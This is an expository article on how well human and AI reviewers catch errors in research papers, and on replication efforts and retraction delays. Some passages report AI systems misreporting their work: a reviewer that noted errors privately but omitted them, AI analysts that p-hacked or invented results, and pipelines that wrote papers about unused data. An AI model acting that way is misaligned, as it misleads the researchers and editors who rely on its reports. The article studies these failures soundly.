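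Reviewers also do better when told what to check. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested whether reviewers could tell if 119 real manuscripts on randomised trials had properly reported nine aspects of each trial. The usual review process got 5.03 of the nine right on average. Junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had a checklist tool and a short online course, got 6.39.

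### Errors in papers that passed review

If reviewers miss this much, published papers should contain many errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the model GPT-5 to search for them in 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. It then rechecked its findings, dropped those that seemed wrong, and marked any mistakes that might change a result or mislead readers as potentially substantive.

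The tool flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. For NeurIPS papers the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and for ICLR papers from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. The same tool checked every year's papers, so better detection can't explain the rise. Longer appendices might explain it, but the NeurIPS count also rose when the tool checked only the first ten pages of each paper. Bianchi and colleagues point to rushed deadlines and overworked reviewers, but they didn't test either explanation.

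Some of the flags counted in these figures are wrong. To find out how many, Bianchi and colleagues divided 60 papers among themselves and checked all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Some false alarms came from the software that converts a PDF to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign, making a correct formula wrong.

Bianchi and colleagues judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive. In one paper, an invalid step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Most of the other mistakes were minor, such as a paper that gives 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in its table. The share of substantive mistakes is probably too high for papers in general, because they drew the 60 papers from those in which the tool had already flagged something potentially substantive. They were also checking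 their own tool, and they admit that people disagree about what counts as substantive.

They measured recall by planting 90 errors in five of their own papers, and the tool found 60% of them. If its precision and recall are the same for ordinary papers, the average of 5.9 flags per 2025 NeurIPS paper corresponds to about 4.9 real mistakes found and 3.3 missed, or roughly eight in all. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that small errors are normal in papers that passed review at a top conference.

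### AI reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Early results for AI reviewers were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 errors in 83 papers whose authors had admitted the mistakes. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Son and colleagues scored precision harshly, counting every flag that wasn't on their list as false. They thought the papers were very unlikely to contain further errors, which is hard to reconcile with what Bianchi and colleagues found in AI papers later that year.

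That November, in *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in papers, each undermining a central claim. GPT-5 did best. Its top ten guesses included the error 39.1% of the time, and its top three included it 19.2% of the time.

By June 2026 the scores were much higher, at least in mathematics. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single request, and Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

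The tool first divides a paper into overlapping parts and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate agents then check each part with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web for signs that the agents invented something. Jayaram and colleagues explain why they didn't just run one model many times. If each run raises ten issues and has a one-in-ten chance of finding the critical error, somebody has to read about 100 issues to find it.

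The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues left out the duplicated images in which o3 had found nothing, and they gave credit for any logically equivalent description of an error. Newer models may also have been trained on the retraction notices. Nobody counted false alarms in this test.

Google also offered the tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning), and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% reported that it had found a significant gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and 31% had run new experiments because of its feedback. At STOC, 12% of 124 authors reported such a gap. Only 65% of the ICML authors and 56% of the STOC authors found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and they commonly complained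 that the tool marked correct proofs as wrong. Authors whom the tool had helped may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

Other AI reviewers did far worse in the same period. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 165 papers submitted to ICLR, 55 of which also had versions with planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the 145 errors, and 22.2% when they were also instructed to cross-check the paper's claims. They never noticed a reversed trend, such as accuracy being described as falling with depth when the tables show it rising. Giving them the figures made them find fewer errors and award higher scores. Half of the reviews written without the figures described figures anyway.

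The models' scores were also of little use. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages ranged only from 7.0 to 8.1 across all groups. Alharbi attached famous universities to some copies and invented, minor ones to others, and neither the scores nor the detection rates changed noticeably. This is an advantage over human reviewers, who tend to favour prestigious authors, although the models' scores varied so little that they left little room for favouritism.

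The reviewer built into The AI Scientist v2 also missed most errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. The AI Scientist's reviewer mentioned 21% of the errors, and the best system, also called ProReviewer, mentioned 27%. In some cases ProReviewer identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

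Two other tests from 2026 show more fully what AI reviewers catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with the AI model Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including faults in statistics, causal reasoning, measurement and the generality of the claims. The first set was too easy for leading models, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader should notice.

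The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they missed different errors. Running one model three times added nothing. Another commercial service, Refine.ink, caught 57 errors, including the most that no other system caught. It cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

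All seven errors that nobody caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system pointed out that they were missing. This is worrying because seven contributors to the Loss-of-Confidence Project admitted to p-hacking that involved unreported choices of this kind. Human reviewers often miss omissions too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

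Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. About 440 of them matched no planted error, and nobody knows how many of those were right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, so small differences between systems mean little.

### Numbers are easier than citations

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, made three copies of each, and inserted up to four errors per copy. The 357 errors covered four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general) and three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be 0.35 in the abstract but 0.34 in the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to 115.

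Twelve AI reviewers read the papers, and a panel of three other models decided which errors each review had found. When one of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions without seeing the panel's verdicts, 127 agreed. In the other five, the panel had been too generous. The strongest systems found the following shares of the errors:

| System | Field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
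|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |

Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and has to read the cited papers. Reading them helped most in astrophysics, where no other system found more than 27% of the citation errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, the models seem to have known the literature well enough not to need them.

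Claude Code and GPT-5.5 had nearly 6,000 words of instructions in these runs. When Zubeldia and colleagues instead used a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code's score in astrophysics fell from 61% to 29%. With the same short request, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that AI entirely wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, against the conference's rules. The number of errors such reviews catch must depend heavily on which model the reviewers used and what instructions they gave it.

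Severity mattered less than one might expect. These are the average detection rates across all the systems except two small open models, which found almost nothing:

| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
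| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

In astrophysics, the systems missed about three quarters of blatant citation errors, such as reversing the conclusion of the cited paper. Among general errors, they were better at finding "subtle" ones, such as typos, than "clear" ones, such as conflicts between methods and results or appeals to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. Reviewing AI-written research requires the opposite strength, because pipelines like The AI Scientist have written fluent papers about data they never used.

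### When most alarms are false

On the unaltered papers, most systems were right more often than the early results suggested. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, and the judges considered only three clearly false. Excluding the two small models, the share of clearly false flags was below 9% for every system in astrophysics and at most 23% in machine learning. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with judges rejecting 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The judges were AI models, and they agreed with each other less about false alarms than about planted errors.

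But 106 flags on 15 papers is about seven per paper, so a flag of any kind can't help an editor decide which papers to worry about. An editor needs to know which papers have a serious flaw. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers do, and that a tool flags 70% of these and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 35 flawed papers and 95 sound ones:

precision = 35 / (35 + 95) = 27%

Nearly three quarters of the tool's 130 alarms are false, even though it correctly passes 90% of the sound papers. This is mainly because sound papers are so much more common than flawed ones. If 200 of the 1,000 papers had serious flaws, the same tool would flag 140 of them and 80 sound papers, and 64% of its alarms would be right. With 50 flawed papers, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 79%.

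An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore do a lot of harm. An editor who sent all 130 to an expert would find a serious flaw in about one in four, compared with one in twenty for papers chosen at random. Of the 870 papers the tool doesn't flag, 15 are flawed, so an unflagged paper has a 1.7% chance of a serious flaw, down from 5% before screening. Whether the tool is worth using depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and how long an expert takes to dismiss a false alarm.

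### What planted errors can't show

Researchers plant errors in papers so that they know what a reviewer should find. Xi and colleagues point out that retraction notices are often too vague to use for checking a reviewer's answer. But a planted error may not resemble a real one, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Suppose a tool catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 20% of badly designed comparisons. It would score 55% on a test with equal numbers of each. It would catch only 27% of the serious errors in real papers if nine in ten were badly designed comparisons and the rest were arithmetic slips.

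The score also depends on how hard the tester makes the errors. Litvak's first set would have made the same models look almost perfect.

A planted error usually contradicts the rest of the paper, because the tester changes one sentence and leaves everything else alone. But many real errors leave the paper consistent. If somebody pastes a column of wheat yields one row too low, for example, every later table, graph and conclusion follows from the same wrong numbers. SPOT uses real errors but still has this problem, because Son and colleagues left out any that a reader could detect only with outside data or code.

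A reviewer needs more than the paper to find such errors. Luo and colleagues' auditor did little better than chance until it had the logs and code. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that also rebuilds and reruns selected experiments, which can expose gaps that the manuscript doesn't show. Its developers tried it on 30 unfinished papers and report 70.6% agreement with its feedback, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors it missed.

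### A stronger check on what is written down

None of these tests had people and AI systems search for the same planted errors. The *BMJ* reviewers' 29% and GPT-5.5's 71% come from different papers with different errors, and the *BMJ* reviewers could stop once they had seen enough to reject a paper. Still, AI reviewers now seem good at noticing wrong sums, faulty equations and contradictions, which human reviewers often lack the time to look for. They can check every paper cheaply; a Skepthical review costs about $2.41. AI probably does strengthen this part of peer review, as long as people choose a capable model, tell it what to check and verify what it reports.

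The case for AI review is much weaker for missing information, misused citations and faults in the underlying data. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out novelty, importance and whether the experiments were adequate, because such judgements have no clear right answer. Human reviewers are still needed for these judgements, and an AI report could make them less independent. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that reviewers who all see the same AI report may miss the same problems it does, and suggests giving it to only one of them.

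AI review may do the most good before submission, as in Google's trials. An author who learns of a mistake then can confirm and fix it privately, without having to announce a correction or persuade readers to accept it. Correcting a published paper still takes all four steps. Bianchi and colleagues identify the paper with three undermined results only by its conference, year and topic, so someone relying on that paper would be unlikely to learn of the error from their study.

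## Replication by people and by AI agents

To find faults in the data behind a paper, somebody has to repeat the analysis or collect new data. Researchers rarely did either when Ioannidis made his estimates for psychology in 2012, which is why many of his figures were guesses. Researchers have since replaced some of those guesses with measurements for the social and behavioural sciences.

They come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and tested some of those claims for reproducibility, robustness and replicability. *Nature* published the three main papers in April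 2026.

### What SCORE found

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to get the data behind 600 papers. Data were available for 144 papers (24%). For another 38, the team obtained the original source data, such as census records, and could try to rebuild the dataset. They assessed 143 papers and reproduced the reported results at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. "Approximately" generally meant within 15% of the original figures.

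Success depended heavily on what the original authors had shared:

| What the team had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data only | about 73% | about 43% |
| Source data only | 38% | 11% |

So about one paper in ten failed even when the team had everything it needed. Lack of access was a bigger obstacle, because outsiders have confirmed the numbers, at least approximately, in only about 105 of the 600 papers, and for most of the rest they had nothing to check. Newer papers may do better. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that 27% of the sampled journals required authors to share data in 2018, and 52% did in 2025.

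In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the original data to at least five analysts, who each decided how to test the claim. They compared results using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 cm, so a d of 0.05 would be a difference of about 3.5 mm. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions held up better, as analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses. They found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. Disagreement between analysts is therefore a bigger problem for people who need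 to know how much a policy helps than for people who only need to know whether it helps.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but only 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern. About 40% showed no clear effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

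Some of this shrinkage is expected, because the team chose only positive results, and some of those were lucky. The success rate also depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong, because the two studies always differ in some way. If a 2009 study showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a replication today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the picture mattered in the original study.

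SCORE researchers also found that different measures of credibility are only weakly related. A paper that passes the easiest check, reproducibility, may therefore be only slightly more likely to replicate than one that fails it.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

If people could predict which findings will fail to replicate, they could spend their replication budgets where they would learn most. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues tested two ways of making these predictions. In one, participants traded assets linked to replication outcomes, and the market price served as a forecast. In the other, groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. The markets classified 73% of outcomes correctly and the groups 68%, which is fairly good, though the test used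 only 37 replications.

Machines did worse than people at judging which claims would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three automated systems, including a market in which bots traded. None could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

Newer systems have improved on this. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a competition in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and it scored them by the Brier score:

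Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, while always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that eight of 15 teams beat 0.25 in the last round. In that round, 61% of the claims that the models rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest.

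These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because they use each team's best entry, which nobody could have picked in advance. The last round also covered only 41 claims. But a gap of 32 percentage points would help a funder who can afford only a few replications decide where to start.

### What follows a failed replication

A failed replication should make researchers rely less on the original finding, and how often they cite it gives a rough idea of whether they do. In 2022 von Hippel examined 98 psychology papers from 2008 that a large project had tried to replicate in 2015. Compared with papers that replicated, those that failed lost 5% to 9% of their citations, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

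In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared papers from psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, both before and after the failure became public. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results also attract citations.

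The claim that weak findings get more citations is open to criticism. Citation counts are very uneven, so one or two famous papers can shift an average substantially. The gap was widest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and only eight of the 21 papers in that group had failed to replicate. The finding that a failed replication hardly changes how often a paper is cited is better supported, because von Hippel found much the same with a different method.

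A citation doesn't show that the author believes the result. Still, if so few authors mention the replication, many of them probably never heard of it. Von Hippel recommended that databases and search engines show replications more prominently. An AI system that searches the literature could easily look for replications of every study it cites, but somebody would have to keep a reliable list of which replication belongs to which study.

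### How unpublished results let false claims harden

Authors can only cite published replications. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and data from SCORE show how strongly the published record favors significant results. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 claims (90%) were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis in those papers were true and every test had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of the results would be significant.

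A worked example shows what this does to a false claim. Suppose that researchers test the claim 1,000 times and that 5% of the tests support it by chance. Journals publish all 50 positive results but only one in ten of the 950 negative ones, which makes 95. The share of published tests that support the claim is then

50 / (50 + 95) = 34%

instead of 5%. Nobody has cheated, and every published study may be sound.

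A positive result should count for more than a negative one, so 34% support is stronger evidence than it may seem. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the claim is true (0.80 / 0.05). A negative result is only 4.75 times as likely when the claim is false (0.95 / 0.20). It therefore takes about 1.8 negative results to cancel one positive result, and the journals in this example publish 1.9 for each positive one. Readers who don't allow for the missing studies will find the evidence almost evenly balanced, and chance will decide whether they lean toward the claim or against it. If journals published only one negative result in 20, the same readers would become steadily more confident in a false claim.

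*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a research community comes to accept a claim as fact or reject it. The community updates its belief after each published test and stops testing once it is confident enough either way. When journals published too few negative results, the community often accepted false claims as facts. Further tests would have exposed the mistake, but researchers had no reason to run them. Nissen and colleagues found that true and false claims would be easier to tell apart if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance.

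### Who would see the logs

A research pipeline that logs every run could in principle remove this bias. If one pipeline had run all 1,000 tests, anyone with the full log would see 50 positive results and 950 negative ones, and would drop the claim.

But if the company running the pipeline releases every positive run and only one in ten of the negative ones, readers are back at 34%. They would have no way to notice, because a missing log looks the same as a run that never happened. The company may also have commercial reasons to keep failures private, since a list of what didn't work shows competitors what it is trying to do and saves them from trying the same things.

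Medicine faced a similar problem with drug trials, and many journals now refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Pipelines could likewise post each question to a public register before starting work on it. Outsiders could then see that a company had begun 1,000 tests and reported 145. They would still have to decide what counts as a test, because many automated runs end in a crash or a coding error and provide no evidence about whether the claim is true. A funder, journal or regulator with the power to require registration would also have to do so.

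### Agents that repeat other people's analyses

AI agents have made the most progress at repeating analyses of existing data, but how well they do depends on what people give them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two agents, Claude Code and Codex, reproduced the results of a social science study exactly every time they had its code. When they had only a description of the methods, they matched the exact figures in about 1% of cases or fewer, but still got the direction and statistical significance right 69% and 78% of the time.

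*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 48 papers in economics and political science. One model extracted a description of each paper's methods, without any results. An agent then received this description, the original data and the paper's tables with the numbers blanked out, and had to write code to fill in the numbers. Kohler and colleagues checked for signs in the agents' activity that they had looked up the answers.

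Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, came within the original's margin of error more than 80% of the time. These figures leave out coefficients an agent failed to produce. The best agent produced 86% of all the coefficients, so it matched the original's sign for roughly 78% of the total.

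The most common cause of a mismatch seems to have been the paper itself. One paper didn't explain how its data recorded party membership, so one agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly guessed 200. Kohler and colleagues used an AI model to assign causes, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 labels they checked, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the example shows that authors could also use automated reproduction to check, before publication, whether a stranger can follow their methods.

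Treating a mismatch as evidence against a paper would be risky. People had already reproduced all 48 papers in this study, so every mismatch would have been a false alarm about the published numbers. The agents were also inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of them three times on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than the original's margin of error.

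### An agent that agrees with the paper

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE. For each study, the model received the paper, a dataset and a plain statement of the claim, and wrote its own analysis five times. It produced no usable result for 11 studies. Among the other 169, its average estimate was within 0.05 of the original (in Cohen's d) for 24% and within 0.20 for 50%, and it reached the original conclusion for 80%. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the model used replication data, which lowered the rates.

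Human analysts had already worked on 82 of these studies, nearly all with the original data. This allows a rough comparison:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of the original | 40% | 28% |
| Within 0.20 of the original | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |

Each run cost at most $5, so the five runs for each study cost at most $25. In the human project, 507 analysts took several years to cover 100 studies.

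The model's higher agreement with the papers may not be a strength. It disagreed with the original conclusion in about four of the 82 studies, and the human analysts did in about 14. If those 14 findings are fragile, an editor relying on the model would miss most of them. The model's estimates also correlated moderately with the original results (0.46) but barely with the human reanalyses (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the people were free to choose any defensible analysis, whereas the model may have stayed close to the paper it had just read.

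Withholding the methods section, or everything except the abstract, barely changed the model's success rate. This suggests the model was not simply copying the methods, but an abstract usually still reveals the main finding. Some of the papers may also have been in the model's training data. Holtdirk and colleagues looked for signs of memorised results and found none, though they accept that earlier exposure could have helped in subtler ways.

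An editor can't tell from any of this how often an agent would catch a finding that fails to replicate. Measuring that requires a test that includes such findings. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes one, ReplicatorBench, which contains both replicable and non-replicable studies, so an agent that always agrees with the paper will do badly.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

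When many people analyse the same data independently, they often disagree. In the best-known example, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Such projects are rare because they take months or years to organise, but anyone can now start a hundred AI analysts in an afternoon.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a pilot study in which AI agents disagreed much as human teams do, although one might expect copies of the same model to give the same answer. Developers train agents to give the best response, so the study examined whether the agents would all settle on a single best analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), two AI agents also reached different conclusions from the same task and data.

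Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets, including the one on referees. They used four models and five sets of instructions. They told some AI analysts that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible. They told another group to look for analyses that supported it, and openly encouraged the last group to p-hack. An AI auditor then read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

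Even among the runs that passed, estimates for one dataset ranged from negative to positive. The instructions also made a large difference. Depending on the dataset, analysts that Bertran and colleagues encouraged to p-hack supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the p-hacking runs, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions, but many slanted analyses passed because each choice was defensible. Telling the analysts only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Similarly, when Holtdirk and colleagues asked their model to be supportive or sceptical, the share of close matches changed by only four percentage points.

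A dishonest researcher could therefore run a hundred analyses, publish the most convenient one and show a clean log for it. Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the prompts and the results of many alternative analyses. These would show how much the answer depends on the analyst, which a single human analysis cannot show.

Hullman doubts that readers would know how to interpret many analyses of the same claim. If 70 analyses out of 100 support a claim, the claim isn't 70% likely to be true, because the 100 aren't a random sample of anything. Somebody chose which ones to include, and experts disagree about which are reasonable. Hullman also cites an estimate by Fishman and Sekeres that economics papers, which commonly report about 50 such checks, would need about 7,000 to keep false discoveries at the same rate now that AI has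 made analyses so much easier to run.

A range of AI results may also be too narrow. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Claude Code's estimates varied less than those of human teams on some outcomes, and Hullman mentions two other studies with similar findings. A reader who took such a range as the full uncertainty would be overconfident. It is also unclear how far agents that share a model count as independent analysts.

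### Collecting new data

AI agents can't correct a fault in how people collected a dataset by reanalysing it, however many of them try. A replication might reveal the fault, and it doesn't always need a new experiment. In SCORE, 66 of the 164 replications used existing data that the original study hadn't used, such as another survey. These succeeded about as often as the replications that used newly collected data (51% and 48%). AI agents could do much of this work if suitable data exist.

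The other 98 papers needed new data, mostly from people. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe an AI system that ran a psychology experiment of this kind. Several of them work for Explore Science, the company that built it. The system proposed hypotheses about visual memory and mental imagery, planned the study, calculated how many participants it needed, and prepared the recruitment page on a website where people are paid to take part in studies. After 288 people took part, it spent more than eight hours on a typical analysis and wrote the papers.

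The research was described as autonomous, but people supplied the memory and rotation tasks and the imagery questionnaire, obtained ethics approval, checked the settings, launched the experiment by hand and monitored data collection. The system produced three papers from this one experiment. It had calculated that the third study needed 566 participants to detect the relationships it was testing, but it used the same data as the other two, with 277 usable participants, and reported that the relationships were negligible.

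Expert reviewers praised the statistics and the writing but found errors that a replication might run into. One paper gave different numbers of participants in different places. Another stated one threshold for excluding data in its plan and used a different one in its analysis. Wehr and colleagues reran the third study five times from the same question and data, and the system reached the same broad conclusion each time, though its analyses differed considerably. The reruns tested only robustness, since nobody recruited a second group of participants.

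Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114 in model fees, while payments to participants came to about $4,500, or nearly $16 each. At that rate, the 545 participants in the median SCORE replication would cost about $8,500. Cheaper models would hardly reduce the total. Automation could save researchers months of work, which is often what keeps people from attempting replications, but testing a published claim would still cost thousands of dollars.

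## Retracted results that go on being cited

Von Hippel found that a failed replication hardly changes how often researchers cite a paper. A retraction should have more effect because it comes from the journal itself. But it is only the third of the four steps to a full correction, and the people who relied on the paper still have to act on the retraction.

### From the first complaint to a decision

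Authors start many retractions. Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024), in *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, read 884 retraction notices for medical research, leaving out cases of gross misconduct. Authors started the retraction in 40% of cases, and 31% of the notices didn't say who had. Some of the mistakes were simple slips, such as swapping the experimental and control groups. Half of the papers had been in print for a year or less when they were retracted.

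The retraction notices came from a list that ended in March 2020, so a paper from 2018 could appear only if its journal had retracted it within about two years. This cutoff probably makes retraction look faster than it is.

Outsiders who report problems can wait much longer. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, wrote to journals about 891 papers that showed signs of fabricated data, plagiarism or other serious faults. By the end of April 2024 the journals had decided only 263 of these cases (30%). Some of the complaints were recent, but many older ones were still open too:

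| Year of complaint | Papers | Still undecided in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 62 | 26% |
| 2021 | 187 | 51% |
| 2022 | 351 | 78% |
| 2023 | 199 | 86% |

Shivantha and colleagues estimate a median wait of 38 months, allowing for the recent complaints. A committee of the British House of Commons had recommended two months in 2023.

When journals did reach a decision, they usually agreed that something was wrong. In 86% of cases they either retracted the paper (152 papers) or attached an expression of concern, a formal warning that the paper may be unreliable (75 papers). The share may be lower among the 628 undecided papers, since journals may have dealt with the clearest cases first. But if only half of those are unreliable, more than 300 unreliable papers are still circulating without a warning.

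The wait depends partly on the publisher. Elsevier took a median of 42 months, while Karger, which had only nine of the papers, took seven. Many journals follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which set no deadlines and recommend an investigation by the authors' own institution, even though that institution has an obvious interest in finding nothing wrong. *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* describes an extreme delay. Critics raised concerns about the work of the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii in 2000, but the fraud was publicly confirmed only in 2012, with a recommendation to retract 183 trials.

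Publishers also disagree about what deserves a retraction. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that practice varied on every dimension it measured. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, describes its threshold as "extremely high".

AI tools that find suspicious papers won't shorten these delays by themselves, because the cases are waiting for an editor to investigate them and more complaints would make the queue longer.

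### Databases that disagree

After a journal publishes a retraction notice, the databases where people look up papers still have to record it. Schneider, Salami and colleagues (2023) combined the retraction lists of four large databases (Crossref, Scopus, Web of Science and the one kept by the news site Retraction Watch). Of the 49,924 papers on at least one list, only 1,593 (3%) were on all four.

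Part of this gap is harmless, because no database covers every journal. But *Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024) reports discrepancies in the retraction records of more than one in five of these papers. In *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) compared 11 databases, looking only at the papers each one covered, and still found wide disagreement.

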